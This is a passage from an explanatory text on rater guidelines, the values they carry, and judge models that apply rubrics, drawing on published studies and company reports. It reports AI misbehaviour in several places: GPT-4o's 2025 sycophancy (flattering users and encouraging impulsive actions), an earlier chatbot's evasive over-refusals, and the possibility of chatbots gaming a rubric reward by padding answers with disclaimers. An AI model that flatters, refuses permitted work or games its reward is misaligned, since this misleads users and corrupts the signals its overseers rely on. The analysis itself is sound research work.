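One problem with user feedback is that little of it is explicit. Across 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a question. Repeating a question often means the answer failed, but it can also mean the user wanted another version. Another problem is that the people who click may differ from other users. Raters can judge whatever conversations a developer chooses to sample, which is a considerable practical advantage.

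### What users reward and what guidelines can protect

Even plentiful user feedback can mislead a developer, because an answer that pleases people may not serve them well. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

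Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

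Such a shift can happen even when the guidelines and the raters' judgments stay the same. Suppose the total reward is a score for following the guidelines plus w times a score for expected user approval. A candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the guidelines and 2 points lower on approval, so the difference in total reward is 1 − 2w. The candid answer's reward is 0.6 higher when w = 0.2 and 0.6 lower when w = 0.8. Using the formula from the previous section, with a drift penalty of β = 0.2 and a chatbot that starts out giving each answer half the time, training would make the chatbot candid in about 95% of cases with the lower weight and 5% with the higher one.

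OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

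The episode is good evidence that optimizing a chatbot for users' immediate approval is unsafe. Someone who wants to quit their job in a rage may enjoy a chatbot's encouragement but regret following it. Guidelines that penalize flattery can protect that person's longer-term interests. So can guidelines that make raters check facts, since users often can't do this themselves or don't have the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) is based on similar reasoning. In that study, two raters from a university's professional counseling program coded chatbots' replies to people seeking emotional support. Clinical training may help raters notice a reply that feels comforting but leaves someone worse off.

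The sycophancy episode is weaker evidence for rulebooks themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before release, so the rule did not keep the sycophantic model from reaching users. Experienced testers did notice a problem, relying partly on their own judgment and taste. A rater restricted to a checklist without an item on flattery might well have passed the same answers. Project Lily's raters now check for sycophancy explicitly, which closes this gap, but they do so only because users had already run into the problem.

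After the episode, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it uses. That would bring the measure closer to what users need. A tenant could report a week later whether the shortened email got the boiler repaired, which no one can know when a rater judges the email or the tenant gives it an immediate thumbs-up. But few people would bother to answer, and the result would also depend on the landlord.

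## Which values guidelines carry and who gets to see them

A rule against flattery protects some users from bad advice, but it also reflects an opinion about how a chatbot should treat people. Guidelines contain many such opinions, and most don't look like value judgments. Some are in the definitions and worked examples. Others enter when the writers leave something out and raters fill the gap with their own assumptions.

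### Definitions and the "preachy" answer

Project instructions for Google and Meta that leaked in 2025 required raters to mark "preachy" answers. This rule assumes that users have already decided what they want to do, that the chatbot's job is to help them do it, and that unrequested moral comments make an answer worse. It looks like a rule about manners because few people want a lecture from a chatbot.

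OpenAI has published guidance with much the same effect. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, with a note that the industry is heavily regulated, while an answer that opens with ethical questions for the user to consider is a violation.

There is a good case for this rule, since selling tobacco is legal and the user presumably knows that smoking kills people. OpenAI also argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Still, someone who thinks that selling cigarettes is seriously wrong could reply that writing the plan without comment also takes a side. If raters follow the rule, their labels will not reflect that opinion.

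"Preachy" is also a loaded word, because it implies that the moral comment was unwelcome or overdone. A rater who thinks a warning was justified probably won't call it preachy, so the rule leaves raters a lot of discretion. A plainer definition, such as "comments on the ethics of the request without being asked", would be easier to apply consistently and would make the value judgment more obvious to anyone reading the guidelines.

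When guidelines don't give the reasons for a rule, readers have to guess which values led to it. Blum (2025) reported on leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers. Under these guidelines, a claim that AI will take over the world is not dangerous content, and raters should mark it "Unrelated to Safety". Le Bonniec, a critic quoted in the article, saw this as evidence of a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking built into the model. That is possible, but the rule classifies statements in a text, and a person who worries a great deal about AI takeover could agree that a chatbot does no harm by mentioning it.

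### Examples that raters imitate

Worked examples can influence raters in ways the guideline writers didn't intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 English benchmarks, which are sets of test items that measure how well models understand language. Crowd workers had written most of the items, usually questions, after reading instructions with a few examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the finished data.

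On average, 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern, and about 61% of the collected items had it too. In one benchmark about time, all three example questions about duration began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions in the data. In five of the 14 benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the examples. Four of those five had more examples than average, so adding examples doesn't necessarily stop workers from repeating the pattern.

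Some patterns are the natural way to ask a question. To check this, the researchers asked graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions, and ten responded.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions with "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Reference questions with "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in the duration questions | 4 | 10 |
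| Different patterns in the reference questions | 5 | 9 |

"How long" was common even without examples, but the examples nearly doubled its share. Ten people is a very small sample, though the effect went in the same direction in both tasks.

The patterns also affected models. The clearest case is DROP, a benchmark of questions that require arithmetic, where the usual pattern is to ask how many yards, points or touchdowns there were. A model trained only on questions of this type scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The rest were not inherently harder, because the model scored 78.9 on them when Parmar and colleagues trained it on the full data.

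The gaps elsewhere were smaller. On the six benchmarks tested with two sizes of the same model, training only on the pattern left the smaller model 8.6 points worse on other questions and the larger one 4.4. With the full training data, these gaps shrank to 5.2 and 1.4 points. Size helped less in a second family of models. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and a modern chatbot trained on far more text would probably depend less on the wording of one dataset.

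This study is about phrasing rather than values, and its workers wrote questions instead of judging answers. But it shows that people take more from an example than the point it was meant to illustrate. If every good answer in a set of guidelines happens to be long and heavily qualified, raters might start to reward such answers even though no rule mentions them. A reward model could then learn the same preference.

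Parmar and colleagues recommend giving workers more varied examples, for instance by showing each one a different random sample from a growing pool. This makes sense when a project wants varied questions, but it is harder in prescriptive annotation, where different examples could lead raters to apply the same rule differently.

### What raters do when guidelines omit the dialect

The best evidence on omissions comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). Some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless among speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own rules. A rater who sees only the text of a tweet may not recognize the dialect or know that these words are harmless in it.

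The researchers first examined two large collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled for toxic language. In both, tweets with wording typical of African American English were more likely to be labeled offensive or abusive. A model trained on one of the collections wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. For a model trained on the other collection, the equivalent error rates for abusive language were 26.0% and 4.5%.

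They then ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets from the two collections, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions and a different group of raters for each condition. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, as estimated by software, and the third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. All raters judged whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

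| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only information about race significantly changed whether raters were offended themselves. Leaving dialect out of the original guidelines was therefore not neutral, because it left raters to rely on their own assumptions, and about three quarters of the raters in this experiment were white.

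The additional instructions, however, also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and named two that count as harmless in African American English. In the race condition, worked examples gave the label "not toxic" to posts by Black authors that contained such words. Because the raters received a rule and model answers along with a fact about the tweet, the results can't show how much each contributed. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may also have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

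Checking agreement would not have revealed the omission, because raters agree more when most of them share an assumption. Asked whether something was offensive to anyone, raters gave the same answer 76% of the time, which is respectable for such a subjective question.

### Whether the dialect gap persists

More recent studies find similar gaps, including among AI models used as raters. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content identical. Of 19 models, 18 were more likely to label the African American English version toxic, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label it angry, by an average of 15 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine.

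A separate set of 15 short self-introductions produced a much larger gap of 77 points on whether the tone was professional. Many people use "professional" to mean something close to "in standard English", so part of that gap may come from the prompt not defining the word. This explanation doesn't work for toxicity, because a greeting is no more hostile in one dialect than in another.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Rejected Dialects*: reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English, and often scored those texts lower than their mainstream equivalents. These results show that the gap still exists, but not whether telling a rater about the dialect still narrows it, because neither study reports repeating that part of the 2019 experiment.

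*ModelCitizens* (2025) suggests that no single correction will work for every group. It compares how members of a targeted group and outsiders rate the toxicity of the same content. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. An instruction to be more lenient would bring outsiders' ratings closer to those of the first three groups but further from those of Asian raters. To address this properly, guidelines would have to say whose judgment counts for each group, which is a much more visible value judgment than leaving the question out.

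### The accountability argument

Guidelines carry values whether or not anyone intended it, and one reason to write detailed ones is accountability. As Röttger and colleagues point out, people can challenge a belief that is written down. Anyone who reads a guideline that penalizes ethical comments about legal businesses can object to it. But if 20 anonymous raters mark a tobacco business plan as a bad answer because they dislike smoking, people outside the project can't object to that reasoning because they don't know about it.

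OpenAI makes a similar case for its Model Spec, arguing that a public description of intended behavior helps people tell whether something a chatbot did was a mistake or a policy. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate when a chatbot should refuse, and that would be left to the model. Outsiders can also compare versions when a company revises its published rules, whereas a gradual change in who rates the answers leaves no such record.

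The contrast in this argument is slightly exaggerated, because researchers can study raters' intuitions too. Sap and colleagues did so by finding a pattern in finished labels and then testing its cause. Publishing individual labels with information about the raters would make such studies easier, but they are slow, and researchers find only the patterns they think to look for.

Törnberg's second experiment, which changed only the names in 211 short biographies, may be an example of that weakness. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, the reverse of the bias found in studies of human employers. But 18 of the 19 also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors test most often and left the others largely uncorrected. If so, an audit of hiring decisions alone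 would make these models look fair, or even biased in favor of minorities.

Written rules can also hide values that their writers share. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people are not involved in the process. Publishing the guidelines lets those people object, but only after others have written them.

### What researchers and developers publish

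People can only challenge a rule if they can read it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers disclose about their raters. The team used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main conferences on language processing and in a related journal. They include the availability of guidelines among the details every paper should report, whatever the task.

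Papers often reported how raters were recruited, what expertise they had and how much they labeled. They often left out training, language proficiency, pay, demographic background, adjudication and agreement scores, especially when the raters were evaluating a model. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. The model used to extract these details from the papers agreed with a carefully checked sample at an alpha of 0.606, and human readers agreed with one another at 0.585. Even careful readers can therefore disagree about what a paper disclosed.

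These gaps weaken both sides of the accountability argument, because readers need the guidelines to examine a prescriptive dataset and information about the raters to examine a descriptive one. Instructions can be hard to get even for well-known benchmarks. Parmar and colleagues relied on a collection that another team had assembled by getting instructions from the datasets' creators.

Companies vary more in what they disclose. Google publishes its full guidelines for search raters, and NVIDIA describes its raters' rules alongside its dataset. OpenAI has published successive versions of the Model Spec since 2024 and allows others to reuse the text. But the Model Spec mainly describes how a model should behave, and its intended readers include employees, developers, policymakers and the public. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions and does not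 fully describe training. Someone who dislikes the tobacco example can therefore criticize the principle, but without knowing what OpenAI's raters read when they score such an answer.

The public knows about that level of detail largely through leaks, including the internal documents that described Project Lily. In 2025, Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, totaling thousands of pages, from Scale AI, another supplier of raters. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale had kept them in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard and how contractors should address them. Other files covered work for Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI.

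Surge had made the same mistake with its work for Anthropic. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used*, the project documents showed that raters were helping to make Anthropic's AI sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. The project documents also listed websites that raters could use. Surge locked the files soon after Business Insider asked about them, and Blum reports that Scale began restricting its documents too.

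Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed safety manual can help people evade a filter, and a list of a chatbot's weaknesses is useful to competitors. Neither reason seems to apply to a rule about preachiness, which would work just as well if users knew about it. Leaks are a poor substitute for publication. They reveal whatever a supplier failed to protect, often without dates or reasons, and outsiders can't tell whether a rule is still in force.

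### Public input to the Model Spec

OpenAI has also asked the public what its rules should be. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which reasonable people might want different answers, ranked four possible answers to each by their own preference, and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

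The participants ranked answers without reviewing the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers by the Model Spec's rules, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The main differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

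The 80% agreement is encouraging, but it supports the Model Spec less strongly than it seems to. OpenAI chose the requests, and if the figure counts pairs of answers, random choices would reach about 50%. The model had also learned from human preference data earlier in training, so some of its agreement with people may not come from the document. OpenAI concedes that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the rules, and that another model might have ranked the answers differently.

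OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept proposals that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed concerns that the automatic method missed, such as those about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read a much larger set of responses.

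After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, including changes to its guidance on political content, and postponed or rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) identifies two that OpenAI did not adopt, which would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. The company's caution is understandable because participants considered one request at a time, and a person who sees no harm in one tailored political message may not have considered the effect of millions. Participants also ranked answers without weighing risks such as children's safety.

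This makes the exercise closer to a consultation than a vote. OpenAI selected the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept, and it did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It lists most of these limitations itself and admits that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. Still, it published the data and acknowledged that it had not adopted some of the public's preferences, so outsiders can learn more about this process than about most rater guidelines.

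### Recovering the values behind finished preferences

Rankings show what people preferred but not why. One way to find the reasons is to infer them from the choices. Buyl and colleagues did this with a list of 21 principles, and OpenAI did it with an automatic method that proposed rules to explain the disagreements. But several principles can fit the same choices. If long answers tend to be detailed, balanced and respectful in tone, a person who keeps picking them may value any of these qualities, and the data can't show which.

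*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, used a more direct method and published the reasons participants gave when asked what a good answer should do or avoid. After ranking the answers to a request, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add others. The researchers removed unusable entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

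They released the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting views. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that are compatible with one another. To score an answer with the full version, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets, where

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and then divide by the highest achievable score. The fourth root limits the advantage of numbers. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. This protects unusual opinions, but it also gives considerable influence to anyone who uses the top of the scale.

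To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the whole group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The written criteria therefore reflect the group's preferences to some extent but are a weak guide to what a particular person wants.

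The core version did as well as the full one, but this is weak evidence that the discarded criteria had little value, because the test mostly rewards predicting common preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that didn't scold the user, which are the two sides of the argument about preachy answers. The core version includes neither criterion. It recommends warning about the legal risks and challenging the stereotype, so a developer who used only that version would not learn that participants had raised this issue.

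## When a model applies the guidelines in place of a person

Scoring an answer with criteria like those in *CoVal* requires checking it against each one. People can do this for a few thousand answers, but training a chatbot or filtering a busy website can take millions of checks. Developers therefore give much of this work to a judge model, a language model that takes a written rule and an item and returns a verdict.

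### From a written rule to an automatic label

The process usually has four steps:

1. People write a policy or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, often with points for each.
2. A program puts the rule, the item and a required output format into a single prompt.
3. The judge model returns its verdict in that format.
4. The program acts on the verdict. It might block a post, add points to a test score, or pass the result to a chatbot's training as a reward.

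*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of medical questions, gives a judge model a patient's case, a chatbot's answer and one criterion at a time. The model returns "true" or "false" with a short reason, and output the program can't read counts as "false". People wrote the criteria and labeled a sample to check the judge model, but they don't have to grade every answer against every criterion.

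### Constitutional AI

The modern version of this approach began at Anthropic with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers' previous chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with about ten short principles, which they called a constitution.

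The researchers started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended a hacking app. They then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply. The new version said that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy. The researchers repeated this process with principles drawn at random and trained a model on the revised replies.

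In the next stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a judge model chose the better one according to a principle. The company then trained a reward model in the usual way on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. It could now change its definition of harmlessness by editing the list of principles and rerunning the process, without collecting new human labels.

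Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, while the earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. Both the rater and the instructions had changed, so better instructions for people might have achieved some of the same improvement. Bai and colleagues also admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and warn that automating such decisions could obscure them.

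### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge model much discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to reduce it in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* by splitting a policy into simple true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". They had found that models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy.

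Human raters had also caused problems when their instructions were vague. In one experiment, some raters favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

For each statement i, the judge model gives a probability φᵢ that it is true of an answer. The researchers multiply each probability by a weight wᵢ and add the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

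total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

They fit the weights to artificial examples whose correct order follows from the policy. Suppose a user asks for a hateful joke, and the weights are +1 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −3 for complying. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
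| Writes the joke | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.94 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| Apologizes briefly and refuses | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.13 |

The helpfulness score alone would favor the joke, but the total favors the polite refusal. If the judge model misclassified the brief apology as judgmental language and scored it 0.90 on that measure, the polite refusal's total would drop to −0.57. Training would then favor scolding the user, even though nobody had changed the policy.

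On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the chatbot trained with these rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. The difference came mostly from fewer refusals of harmless requests. A chatbot trained only on helpfulness scored 95.8, so the human labels had lowered the combined score. Narrow questions might have helped the human raters too, as OpenAI had found they did with InstructGPT, so this result doesn't show that models are better raters than people.

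The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the model's size. The researchers labeled 518 answers themselves, and the smallest model matched their labels about 44% of the time and the largest about 94%. The second figure may be slightly too high, because they had adjusted the judge's prompts by hand using the same 518 answers.

### Giving the model the policy itself

A conventional content filter is trained on thousands of labeled posts, but not on the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that instead take a developer's policy along with each item and return a verdict and the reasoning that led to it. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and use it the same day.

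This largely avoids the problem of labels that follow an outdated policy, because the developer can edit the text. But human judgment is still part of the process, because OpenAI trained the internal tool these models are based on by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts.

OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the new models. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive, so the company often uses a small, fast filter to pick out items for the reasoning model to examine. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

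OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the larger model had to apply several policies at once, it matched the gold labels on every policy for only 46.3% of items, compared with 52.2% for the internal tool. An item counts as wrong if even one verdict is wrong, so accuracy on individual policies is higher than these figures suggest. With five policies and independent mistakes, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. The report does not give the number of policies, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

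OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A developer can use the reasoning to find misreadings, but shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why a post was removed.

### Rubrics and physicians

Medicine is a good field for testing judge models because physicians can label the same answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

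Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used this method to grade the AI summaries above Google's search results. The summaries received 38.2% of the available points. The researchers also checked the judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. Its grades agreed with the physicians' at a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

Macro-F1 gives equal importance to recognizing criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it misses. If two raters mark the same share of criteria as met, it converts directly to kappa:

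macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

The two results therefore correspond to kappas of roughly 0.41 and 0.36. The judge model does about as well as another physician would, but both kappas are well below the usual threshold of 0.8. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though they had to judge only whether an answer met one written criterion in each case.

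Zheng and colleagues report a similar result with a newer judge. Across answers from 11 chatbots, two groups of physicians agreed with each other at an average macro-F1 of 0.772, and GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians at 0.759. However, GPT-5.1 was much stricter. On average, it marked 36.9% of the 30 criteria for each answer as met (about 11), while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% (about 15 and 16). A judge can therefore have a consistent bias even when its agreement score is similar to the physicians' own. Strictness matters less when a developer only wants to rank chatbots, as long as the judge is equally strict with all of them.

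A much smaller model that the researchers trained on physicians' verdicts reached 0.826, higher than the agreement between the physicians. The test used chatbots that were not in the training data, but the medical cases were apparently the same, so some of the model's success may come from having learned how these physicians read these criteria.

More specific rubrics seem to help judge models, much as detailed criteria helped people in the Twitter study. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared its structured rubrics for health questions with a method based on general principles. Agreement between the judge and a panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. The gain was larger for explanations (0.304 to 0.657) than for symptoms (0.540 to 0.724).

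Developers can also use a rubric score as a reward, as in OpenAI's rule-based method, but a rubric that works well as a test may not work well as a reward. In *ClinConsensus*, chatbots met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical details of the case. Every criterion counts equally, so a chatbot rewarded for its total could raise its score by adding more disclaimers. Zheng and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested almost never reached a good score this way, which is reassuring about the rubric as a test, but training on it would make this kind of exploitation more likely.

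### Consistency, agreement and following the rule

Developers sometimes call a judge model "reliable" without saying what they have measured. The word can mean at least three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model repeats its own verdict | Run the same prompt several times | A mistake that it makes every time |
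| Whether it agrees with people | Compare it with independent human raters | Mistakes that the people make too |
| Whether it follows the rule as its authors meant it | Compare it with labels from the authors | Kinds of cases that the authors did not label |

People can be inconsistent when they judge the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and confirmed their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline condition, only 53% of the time. The equivalent figure for the HealthBench physicians is unknown because none of them judged the same case twice. A model can easily do better on this measure. In another medical benchmark, a jury of models scored 0.47 for reliability and clinicians scored 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the difference to the models' greater consistency, not to better judgment.

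Suppose each physician gives the verdict that a criterion's author intended 87% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two physicians will then agree in 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77% of cases, about the rate in HealthBench. A judge model that is also right 87% of the time will agree with a physician just as often. But a majority of three physicians will be right about 95% of the time, because two of them will seldom be wrong on the same case. If three copies of the judge all make the same mistakes, their majority will still be right only 87% of the time, even though their kappa with one another is 1.

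This is why near-perfect agreement among copies of one model is such weak evidence that they read the guidelines correctly. The copies have the same training, so if one misreads a phrase, the others will probably misread it too. The Croatian moderators who all passed the Knin cartoon made a similar shared mistake, but they were separate people who could have noticed it independently. The calculation also assumes that there is one intended verdict, and checking a judge is harder when several verdicts are defensible.

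Using models from different companies helps, though perhaps less than hoped. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared labels for community conversations from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama with the majority verdict of human raters. The two models had F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.44 against people, but 0.62 against each other. They had apparently learned a partly shared reading of the labels that differed from most people's.

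### Finding faults in the rules

Disagreement between models can be useful because it may point to a fault in the written rules. Zhang and colleagues used it this way to stress-test model specifications, collecting answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, they scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each of the two conflicting values. They counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the scores for either value reached 1.5, as it does when half the answers score 6 and half score 3. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

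The researchers then looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models broke the company's Model Spec. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. All five models broke the Spec on 9.7% of the requests on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. Some of these cases came from the contradictory rules already described, and others from terms open to several readings. For instance, one model's advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions stressed fairness, while another's stressed the market. Both answers broke the rule to be objective, but it isn't obvious what a fully objective answer would have been.

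Disagreement among the judge models also revealed unclear wording. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problems, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. In one case, a user asked for the details of a bank's system for approving loans, and the chatbot gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the answer because it was educational, but o3 rejected it because it had no disclaimer about financial advice. A hundred copies of either model would probably have agreed with one another and looked perfectly reliable. Only comparing the two models shows that the rule needs a clause on when a disclaimer is necessary.

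The method works less well when models share a behavior. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the Model Spec, which tells models to present any point of view and to write a tobacco company's business plan without moral comment. The comparison is debatable, because the essay, unlike the business plan, would have to make false claims. But if they are right, looking only for disagreement would have missed the problem. The researchers found it because the judge models had also checked each answer against the spec.

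### When neither people nor models are reliable enough

Replacing people with models doesn't help much if the categories are hard to apply. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from 22 TED talks. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, marked it as affect (a feeling), judgement (an assessment of a person's behavior) or appreciation (an assessment of a thing). A senior researcher labeled 440 sentences to create the gold standard, and three models labeled sentences using similar definitions. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

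| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the researcher more closely than the students did on all three categories, but no figure in the table reaches 0.5. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the students' labels nor the models' are reliable enough to train a classifier.

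The students' mistakes varied from person to person. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one chose appreciation and another chose judgement, although the sentence assesses a period of time and not anyone's behavior. Some had trouble with the English, and the guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated or implied. The models' mistakes were more uniform. All three labeled too many sentences as affect and found only 16% to 22% of the sentences the researcher had marked as judgement, so a majority vote among them would have kept this bias.

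The gold standard is also weaker than its name suggests, because one person produced the labels. The researchers picked the prompt whose output best matched her labels on a separate sample, which may have given the models a small advantage over the students.

### Raters who see a model's suggestion

Many projects have people review a model's labels to try to combine the strengths of both. Schroeder and colleagues tested how independent such reviewers are, in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Five raters read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker's motivation.

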